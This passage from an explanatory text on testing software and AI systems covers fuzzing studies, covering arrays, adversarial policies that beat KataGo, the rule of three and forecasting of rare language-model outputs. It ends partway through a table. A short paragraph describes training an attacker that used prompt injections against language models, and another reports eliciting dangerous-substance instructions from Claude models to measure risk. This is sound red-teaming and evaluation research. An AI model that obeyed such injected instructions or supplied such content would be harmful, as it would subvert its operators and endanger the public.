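The same methods give a small but demanding test for the restaurant assistant. Suppose the menu is headed "Bella Roma" and its QR code contains www.bellaroma.com. The tester photographs the code beside the heading, makes six altered versions of the picture, and asks the assistant each time which address the code contains. The table gives the expected results and shows how two useless assistants would do, one that always guesses the address from the heading and one that always abstains.

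| Picture | Expected result | Guesser | Abstainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain code | www.bellaroma.com | Pass | Fail |
| Same code turned by 90 degrees | www.bellaroma.com | Pass | Fail |
| Same code in dark blue on pale yellow | www.bellaroma.com | Pass | Fail |
| Same code under the heading "Casa Verde" | www.bellaroma.com | Fail | Fail |
| New code with one letter of the text changed | www.bellarola.com | Fail | Fail |
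| Blank square where the code should be | Says there is no code | Fail | Pass |
| Code with its right half covered | Says it can't read the code | Fail | Pass |

The guesser passes the plain code and both of the usual invariance tests because its answer depends only on the heading. It would get a perfect score on a test set with only the first three rows. It fails the tests with the changed heading and the changed letter.

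To change the letter, the tester must generate a new code from the new text. Altering a few modules of the old code would test something else, because error correction should repair the damage and return the old address. Changing "m" to "l" makes a hard case because the new address looks less natural than the old one and the two letters differ by one bit, like the letters that the small QR network confused.

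The tester should run a conventional decoder on every altered picture to confirm the expected result. For example, pale yellow modules on white paper may be unreadable to any scanner, in which case abstaining is the correct response. Some decoders also have trouble reading light modules on a dark background, so that version should have its own row.

Choosing which half of a code to cover takes similar care. The encoder places the text starting from the bottom right corner, so a short address could survive if the tester covered the left half. In a version 3, level L code, covering the right half removes this whole address and about half of the 70 codewords. The 15 correction codewords can replace at most 15 missing ones, even if the reader is given their exact positions.

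The blank square may be the hardest picture for a language model, because the question assumes there is a code. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on altered versions of the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, including some that had no answer. The models reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing, but did poorly when the premise was impossible, usually calculating an answer anyway. The problems were text, and the four models included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but none of the newest, so the result is a reason to test the blank square but doesn't show how current models would handle it.

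Golsefid also applied most of the alterations at five strengths and recorded the weakest one at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. A tester could do the same by covering more and more of a QR code. If the assistant reads 95% of plain codes, the threshold is 76%. Once a conventional decoder can no longer read the code, the expected result changes from the address to an abstention, whereas the expected answers to the maths problems stay the same.

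One restaurant isn't enough, so the tester would repeat the seven pictures with a hundred or more addresses, some without ".com" and some containing rare tokens. Each row needs its own score, because the average over all seven doesn't show that the assistant can't read a single code. The guesser averages 43% and the abstainer 29%. A wrong address should count as a worse failure than an unnecessary abstention.

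## Searching for inputs that make a system fail: random data, combinations and a trained opponent

The seven pictures for testing the restaurant assistant came from guesses about what might confuse it. A tester can also have a computer search for inputs that cause failures, including ones nobody would have thought to try. The computer can generate inputs at random, work through combinations of settings, or train a second program to make the tested system fail.

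### Random characters

In the late 1980s, a computer scientist was typing commands from home when rain on the telephone line added stray characters to them. He expected some noise, but he was surprised that it crashed standard programs.

For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So wrote a program called fuzz that produces random characters. They fed its output to 88 standard tools of the Unix operating system, such as text editors and mail programs. On the six versions of Unix with full results, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the tools crashed or seemed to loop forever. One of the faults came from the same programming practice that had helped an internet worm spread.

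*Fuzzing* now means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to find those that make it fail. The first repeat of the study, *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), reported that many utilities still crashed. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), Miller, Zhang and Heymann tried the same simple method on modern systems. The table also gives the earlier failure rates, taken from University of Wisconsin–Madison notes on the study.

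| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) | 9% |
| MacOS | 76 | 12 (16%) | 7% |
| FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) | Not tested |

The list of utilities had changed and the new tests supplied random data in more ways, so the rise doesn't prove that the software got worse. Some of the faults had been in the code for years, and a few hours of fuzzing could have found them much earlier.

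### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Purely random data rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. Suppose a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with the four letters "MENU". Each byte has 256 possible values, so only about one random file in 4.3 billion (256⁴) gets past this check.

Coverage-guided fuzzing deals with this by recording which parts of the program each input reaches. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing and other technologies*, a set of slides, describes the best-known tool, American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). A fuzzer of this kind works as follows:

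1. The tester supplies a few sample inputs, called seeds.
2. The fuzzer picks one and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit or deleting some bytes.
3. It runs the program on the altered input and records each step from one code location to the next.
4. If the program crashes or hangs, the fuzzer saves the input for the developer.
5. If the run included a step that no earlier run had taken, the fuzzer adds the input to its collection. Otherwise it discards the input.
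6. It goes back to step 2.

Suppose the program checks "MENU" one letter at a time, and each mutation replaces one of the four bytes with a random value. The chance of getting the next letter right is 1/4 × 1/256, or 1 in 1,024. Each correct letter makes the program run new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input. If the fuzzer always mutated its best input, it would need about 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 tries on average. Random guessing would need roughly a million times as many.

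If the program compares all four letters in a single step, "MENX" reaches no more code than "QQQQ", and the advantage disappears. Testers can get round this by giving the fuzzer a dictionary of words the program recognises. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) treats this problem as the central limitation of such methods, which adapt to how the program behaves but don't account for what the inputs mean.

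Code coverage is also of little use in finding inputs that make a neural network fail. An image classifier runs much the same code for every picture, so a picture that it gets badly wrong may not reach any new code.

### What a crash oracle misses

Checking for crashes is a very easy way to test a program on random inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for each input, because a program such as a text editor should never crash, whatever the user types. The same check works on thousands of programs.

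Hangs are harder to judge. In the 2021 study, the researchers waited 300 seconds and then checked by hand that the program wasn't just waiting for more input. Some programs that appear to hang are working correctly. For example, the calculator dc can spend a very long time on a short random input that happens to require a number with hundreds of thousands of digits.

The larger problem is that a program can give a wrong answer without crashing. A test that checks only for crashes would have detected CrowdStrike's faulty sensor, but not a receipt reader that reads 1,200 yen as 12.00.

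Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, measured how much fuzzers miss. They made 141,278 small changes to the code of seven programs, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than or equal to", and counted how many of these planted faults each fuzzer detected. The best one, AFL++, did as follows:

| Outcome | Share of planted faults |
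|---|---|
| The fuzzer never ran the faulty code | 69.1% |
| It ran the code but detected nothing | About 22% |
| It detected the fault | 8.8% |

These figures somewhat understate how well fuzzing works, because some of the changes had no effect on the program's behaviour, so no test could have found them. But the researchers examined undetected faults by hand and found that most did change the program's behaviour and few could have caused a crash.

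With AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports many kinds of memory error even if the program would have kept running, the fuzzer detected 34.2% of the faults it reached, up from 28.3%. But it reached fewer faults, probably because the extra checks slowed the program down, so the overall detection rate rose only to 9.1%.

A tester can detect more failures with random inputs by also checking a relation that the output must satisfy, as in an invariance test. For QR codes, a program can generate a random text, encode it, pass the code to a reader and compare the result with the original text. Within seconds, this test would probably have exposed the missing-ending failure in the small network that Yoda and colleagues trained, because very few random texts end in ".com". Random grids of black and white modules would have been much less useful, since they are almost never valid QR codes and the network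 doesn't crash on them.

### Agents that read the code first

A language model can read a program's source code and work out which inputs might break it. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents do this as part of a larger experiment in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Under human supervision, they wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities from the manuals, without access to the original code. They then audited their own work repeatedly before the researchers fuzzed both the new and the original versions.

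During the audits, the agents looked for suspicious operations in the code, worked out what input would reach them, and ran the program on that input with memory-checking tools. In their version of less, a program for viewing text files, they found more than 200 places where the program used memory before storing anything in it. In their version of the command shell dash, they found that a syntax error in an input containing a zero byte could cause an infinite loop.

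The audits also missed faults. After the agents had fixed one instance of a fault in the file viewer less, later rounds found four more instances. Some findings were wrong, including one that led the agents to break a correct feature of the search tool grep, which the next audit restored.

The researchers had barred the agents from fuzzing, so that it would be an independent test of the finished programs. Fuzzing with random data and with AFL++ then found 24 separate failures:

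| Where the fault was | Human-written versions | AI-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own code | 13 | 2 |
| Libraries it relied on | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

The two fuzzing methods found none of the same crashes. AFL++ found ten and the older random method found seven, although three of those seven were in the program `less`, which the researchers couldn't test with AFL++.

This is good evidence that careful use of agents can produce programs that seldom crash, but not that the programs do what they should. The AI-written version of make, a tool for building software, passed all the agents' own tests and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered this only when they used it on real software, including the Linux kernel.

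The AI-written version of the file-transfer program tnftp avoided one of the original's crashes because it never switches to the user's character set, but for the same reason it silently discards accented letters typed at its prompt. By crash count, this is an improvement, though a user might prefer an occasional crash to losing letters from file names.

Shafique and colleagues didn't ask the agents to audit the human-written versions, so the results can't show whether agents or fuzzers are better at finding faults in existing software. The two approaches seem to complement each other, since fuzzing still found five failures after all the audits were done.

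### Ten settings in 13 tests

Random search is inefficient when a failure depends on a combination of ordinary settings. Testing every combination becomes impossible as the number of settings grows, but may not be necessary. NIST, the US standards institute, studied software failures between 1999 and 2004 and found that one or two factors caused most of them, and progressively fewer depended on three or more.

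Suppose the restaurant assistant has to cope with three conditions that can each be present or absent: glare, a tilted camera and a crumpled menu. There are eight combinations, but four pictures are enough to cover every pair of values:

| Picture | Glare | Tilt | Crumpled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns together contain all four possible pairs of answers. A set of tests with this property is called a covering array. If the assistant fails whenever glare and tilt occur together, the tester will see it fail on picture 4.

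The savings grow quickly with the number of settings. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and italic, that are each on or off, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten options, and each set of three has eight possible values, so there are 120 × 8 = 960 three-way combinations to cover.

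One test covers 120 of the 960 combinations, because it gives a value to every set of three. Covering them all therefore takes at least eight tests, and a well-chosen set of 13 is enough. Thirteen random tests would miss about 170 combinations, since each combination has a 7/8 chance of being absent from any one test and (7/8)¹³ is about 0.18.

The number of tests needed to cover every small set of settings grows slowly as settings are added. According to the slides *combinatorial testing*, 34 on/off switches have 17 billion possible combinations, but 33 tests cover every on/off combination of any three switches, and 85 cover every combination of any four.

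In the four empirical studies that LogiGear Magazine cites, three-way testing detected roughly 90% of the bugs. The guarantee itself is conditional. As Kuhn, in *Combinatorial Testing*, puts it, the tests give strong assurance if no fault needs more than the chosen number of factors, and even then the tester has to consider such things as timing and the choice of values. It can fail in several ways:

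- **The fault needs more factors.** Ten settings have 210 sets of four, with 16 values each, or 3,360 combinations. Thirteen tests can cover at most 13 × 210 = 2,730 of them, so at least 630 go untested. The flight plan that stopped the NATS system had to meet six conditions at once.
- **The tester picks the wrong values.** A setting such as a price has thousands of possible values, and the tester has to choose a few. If the program fails only above 10,000 and the tester tries 5 and 50, no array will help.
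- **The order of events matters.** A list of settings doesn't capture a sequence like the one behind Waymo's crash at the intersection where an officer was directing traffic.
- **One setting blocks another.** Text can't be both subscript and superscript. If the word processor rejects a test because it asks for both, all the other combinations in that test go unchecked.

The tester also needs to know the factors and the right output, which is much easier for a menu of formatting options than for photographs.

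### An opponent trained against KataGo

A third approach is to train one system to make another fail. The best-studied example comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves.

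Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a Go program, the adversary, solely to beat another Go program, KataGo. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position but couldn't see the network's internal values. An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo and learn little, so training began with an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

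The first successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It got the network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the corrected program produced a different and much more effective adversary. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

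This second adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule. The table shows how it did as KataGo searched through more positions before each move:

| Positions searched per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, so more search isn't a practical defence. The last two figures could be off by ten points or more because they come from only 50 games each.

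The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by steering it into positions with rings of stones, which KataGo misjudges. Such rings had rarely or never come up in KataGo's games against itself, so they were out-of-distribution inputs.

People can use the same trick. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Playing without help from a computer, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

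### How the defences fared

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary had almost stopped winning. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence again after more training, along with two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type was causing the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

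| Defence | Positions searched per move | Won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The exception was the 91% result, in which the adversary got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

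The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. After nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, and the adversary that won 81% at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The attackers needed little computing power because they had to find only one weakness that the defence had missed.

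KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general rule. To a person, the variations look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. The vision transformer result also suggests that the original type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against itself may never lead a program to explore such positions. They didn't test this, and their results only cover KataGo versions up to May 2024, so later versions may do better.

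The same pattern has appeared outside games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on a neural network that helps correct errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, but also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. A newly trained attacker then found a different weakness.

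Developers also train attackers against language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacker and several models against each other. The attacker used prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore the ones it should follow. The models became steadily better at resisting attacks in tests not used in training, and they improved faster and ended up more robust than models trained in other ways. But the Go results suggest that a new attacker, trained against the finished model, would be a harder test.

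Training an opponent can take a lot of computation, and other searches may be enough. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which searches directly for situations where a game-playing agent does badly, without training an opponent.

### Strength on average and in the worst case

Let W(o) be the probability that KataGo beats an opponent o. Its average-case strength is the mean of W(o) over the opponents it usually meets, and its worst-case strength is the lowest value of W(o) for any possible opponent:

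average case = E[W(o)], with o drawn from the usual opponents

worst case = min W(o), over all possible opponents

A tournament against professionals estimates the first quantity but gives only an upper bound on the second. A trained adversary can lower that bound a great deal. One adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, so KataGo's worst-case chance of winning at that setting is about 2.7% or less. A stronger adversary might lower the bound further.

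Go is far too complex to expect perfect play from KataGo, and Wang and colleagues expected it to have weaknesses. The surprise was that the weakness took so little computing power to find and was so easy for a person to avoid. Tseng and colleagues therefore set a more realistic standard than perfect play. A robust program shouldn't make game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't, and training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of computing power. They report that none of the defended programs met this standard.

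Go should have been a favourable case for robustness, because KataGo is far stronger than people, its opponents can only make legal moves, and it had trained against an opponent in every game. The results show that a system can be much better than people on average and still have a weakness this bad, though they don't prove that every strong system has one.

### Whether these failures matter in ordinary use

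Ordinary users could easily trigger some of the failures found by automated search. In the 2026 study of Linux utilities, testing with AFL++ showed that tnftp crashes if the user separates two parts of a particular command with a tab instead of a space. Random fuzzing showed that an unmatched quotation mark could also crash it, so an apostrophe in a file name might be enough. Miller's group had reported the quotation mark fault several years earlier.

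Some failures are very unlikely to happen by accident. A search pattern with 27 plus signs in a row can make grep use more than 100 gigabytes of memory, but hardly anybody would type one. It could still matter to a website that runs patterns submitted by strangers, because someone might submit one deliberately.

A developer can sort the results by who could send each input and what it would cause. Faults that a typing mistake or a damaged file could trigger are worth fixing in almost any program. Those that require a deliberate attack matter most if the program accepts input from outsiders.

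KataGo had been public for about three years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in that time. The ring trick was therefore a minor problem for people who used the program to study their own games, but it became a serious one for anyone relying on KataGo to beat opponents who had read about it.

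## What a clean test run proves

A tester may fuzz a program for a week, or show an assistant 300 menus, without finding a failure. This result puts an easily calculated upper limit on how often the system fails on inputs like those in the test, but it doesn't prove that the system never fails.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where

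(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate is below about 1%, and after 3,000 it is below about 0.1%.

The 95% confidence level describes the method, not the particular system. If a system fails on 1% of inputs, about one tester in 20 will still see 300 clean results and wrongly conclude that the rate is lower. The chance that a particular clean run is misleading in this way also depends on how reliable the system was expected to be before anyone tested it.

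The limit rises if the tester sees any failures. For large n, it is about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two. A developer who repairs the fault and tests again until a run has no failures can't then use the 3/n limit. Suppose 20 successive versions each fail on 1% of inputs, and the developer tests each one on 300 fresh inputs. The chance that at least one version passes every test is about 63%.

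Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that regulatory guidance also applies it to side effects reported only after a drug goes on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate, not an estimate of the actual rate.

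### 275 million miles

In a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse, it would have to drive about

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would take 12.5 years. The same formula gives much lower figures for less serious outcomes:

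| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 9 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 4 weeks |

These are minimum distances, and a good fleet could easily fail such a test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take even longer, because the estimate would have to be based on about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the 100 cars.

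Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove such safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars. The arithmetic still applies, though fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Even if none of Waymo's 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025 had involved a death, the upper limit on the death rate would be 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in the RAND report. After a software update, miles driven with the old version are evidence about the new one only if the update didn't introduce a relevant fault.

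### What the limit assumes

The rule of three holds only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the system receives in use. Passing 300 tests on menus doesn't show how an assistant handles QR codes. If the tester instead samples real traffic in which 0.1% of pictures contain a QR code, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The 1% limit would still be correct, because an assistant that failed only on QR codes would fail on at most 0.1% of pictures. But it could still fail every time someone photographed a QR code.

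To put a 1% upper limit on the failure rate for QR codes alone, a tester needs 300 of them with no failures. A random sample would need about 300,000 pictures to include that many. Collecting QR codes deliberately takes far less work, but someone has to think of testing them.

The tests must also be independent. Suppose the tester takes ten photographs of each of 30 menus, and the assistant reads either all ten photographs of a menu correctly or none of them. The tester then has only 30 independent results, and the limit is about 10%.

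A system whose output varies from run to run needs repeated runs as well as varied inputs. *Beyond accuracy: evaluating the reliability of large language models for medical assessment* (2026) reports a study that ran twelve models three times each as tools for automating assessments. Several made no mistakes whenever they finished the task, but failed completely on at least one run. A benchmark that ran them once could have ranked them among the best. Three clean runs wouldn't settle the matter either, since they only rule out a failure rate above 63% per run. (With so few tests, 3/n is a poor approximation, and this figure comes from the exact formula.)

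A clean run also proves less if the checks can miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a trial finds no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a test oracle detects only half of all failures, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

A system with a clean record that satisfies all these conditions can still fail seriously. The UK flight plan system processed 15 million plans before the one that stopped it. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with one failure in every 5 million plans, or about one every 20 months at the rate the system was receiving them. The rule doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers don't choose inputs at random.

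### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

Most test runs do find some failures, and the pattern of those failures contains information about others still to be found. Suppose 1,000 tests reveal 12 kinds of failure, and five of those kinds appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is

5 / 1,000 = 0.5%

The seven kinds that appeared more than once don't enter the calculation. A test picked at random from the 1,000 has a five in 1,000 chance of showing a kind of failure that the other 999 missed, because only five tests showed a failure that appeared once. The picked test is in the same position as a new test run after 999 others, so this chance is a fair estimate for the next test.

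The algebra gives the same result. If failure kind i has probability pᵢ on each test, the chance that test number n reveals a new kind is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

because kind i must occur on that test and on none of the n − 1 before it. The expected number of kinds that appear exactly once in n tests is n times this sum, so dividing the observed number by n estimates the chance. (If a single test can show several kinds of failure, the result is the expected number of new kinds per test.)

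*STADS* (2018), which applies statistical methods from ecology to software testing, traces the estimate to Alan Turing's wartime work on breaking Enigma codes. Ecologists use it to judge how many species they have yet to find in a forest. The paper describes it as quite accurate for large samples, citing a proof that its mean squared error is below 1/n. For 1,000 tests, that guarantees only a typical error of less than about 3 percentage points, which is too wide to be much use for an estimate of 0.5%. The actual error should be much smaller, because a count of five varies by about two through chance, which gives a reasonable range of 0.3% to 0.7%.

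If the tests find no failures, the estimated chance of finding one is zero, which is too optimistic. *STADS* and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) avoid this by counting other discoveries, such as new paths through the code. The first input to expose an error would also count as a discovery, so the chance of finding an error can't exceed the chance of finding anything new.

If a fuzzer has run ten million inputs without a crash, and 50 paths have each appeared only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input finds a new path is 5 in a million. The chance of a first crash should be no higher. The rule of three gives a stricter limit for crashes, 0.3 in a million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for deciding when to stop, because it shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new behaviour.

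Both figures describe the inputs the fuzzer generates, not the ones users send. The estimates are also less reliable for a coverage-guided fuzzer than for purely random testing, because it chooses inputs based on earlier ones, so its tests aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer in testing may get a dangerous one later. If a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, then n samples will nearly always contain no examples of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that testers can't tell from such samples whether the behaviour's probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

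*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a small test. The method estimates the probability that each question produces a bad answer, which can be above zero even if no answer in the test was bad. It then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

Their method assumes that −ln p for the worst question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the factor is 0.75:

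| Number of questions | −ln p for the worst one | Chance that it elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% |

A tester who had measured only the first two rows could forecast the others. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in random samples behave. It is plausible for many distributions but not guaranteed for all.

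Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations, using automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. That is accurate enough to be useful as a warning, but a forecast of 1% could still mean a true probability anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false reassurance. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

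Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

Risk can come from many questions that each look safe, as well as from the worst one. If a million questions each have a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a behaviour, asking them all gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once. The researchers also forecast this combined risk, and their method was more accurate than the log-normal method.

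The method shares the main assumption of the rule of three, that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions the system receives in use. Jones and colleagues studied increases of at most a thousandfold in the number of requests, while deployed models receive billions. They also acknowledge that attackers may adapt their requests to the model.

Later work has tried to measure individual rare events more precisely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method whose estimates could be used in such forecasts. It remains difficult to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour for developers to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for doing this on behaviours that a simple text pattern can define. None of the methods was both efficient and faithful to what the model would write.

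### From test scores to general competence

All these calculations apply only to inputs like those in the test. Someone choosing a general-purpose model also wants to know how it will do on untested tasks.

One argument for optimism is that scores on different benchmarks correlate. A model that beats another at maths will often beat it at science and law as well. Factor analysis, long used in human intelligence testing, can explain many such scores by a few underlying factors. On this view, high scores across many benchmarks are evidence of a general ability that should carry over to new tasks.

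The correlation is useful for choosing between models, but it doesn't show that the better one is good enough. If five assistants have the same ranking on menus as on receipts, the rank correlation between the two is perfect, even if all five fail on 97% of QR codes. A review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, adds that the results of factor analysis apply only to the models and data analyzed.

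The same model can also get very different scores on benchmarks with similar labels. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 90.5% on GSM8K, the school maths problems discussed earlier, but 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a score depends on the benchmark as much as on the model. A buyer who saw only the GSM8K score, under a label such as "mathematical reasoning", would expect the model to do far better on olympiad problems than it does.

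People make this kind of inference from conversations too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of it, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and then estimated again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change their estimate. When they did, software could partly predict the changes.

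Such inferences can make a better model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user correctly decides to trust A only with arithmetic. After seeing B solve multivariable problems, the user trusts it with all three subjects. If the user has one question from each subject, A gives one right answer, while B gives two right answers and one wrong one. B is the better choice if mistakes do little harm, but A is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

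The researchers found this pattern when they combined their predictions of people's beliefs with real models' answers. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little but worse when mistakes mattered a lot, because people became overconfident about the largest models. The researchers didn't observe people using models for real work. A regular user would also see many more answers than the participants did, and might learn where a model fails.

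Learning this is harder if a model fails at easy tasks as well as difficult ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography. The models made more mistakes on questions that people considered difficult, but with few exceptions, they made some at every level of difficulty. Some models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, yet a model might fail on "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed on "3913 + 92 =".

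The earlier models often avoided answering, while the larger ones with more training to follow instructions more often gave a plausible wrong answer. This made some failures harder for users to notice.

The newest models in that study date from 2023, so its failure rates don't describe current systems. Ability is still uneven, though, as GPT-6.1's mistakes in locating cells on an unnumbered game board showed. Scores can be correlated even when ability is uneven, because a model can improve on nearly every benchmark and still have gaps that none of them covers.

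### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to measure general competence instead of guessing at it. Their method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

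The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and found the level on each scale at which each model succeeds half the time. These levels form a profile that anyone can compare with the demands of a new question. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. A user who needs 99% reliability should give the model only questions whose demands are well below its profile, since the model fails half the time at the profile's levels.

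For the predictions themselves, the researchers trained a small classifier on the ratings. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), the preprint of the same work, measured its performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a question the model gets right above one the model gets wrong. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the accurate ones, the results were:

| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average calibration error |
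|---|---|---|
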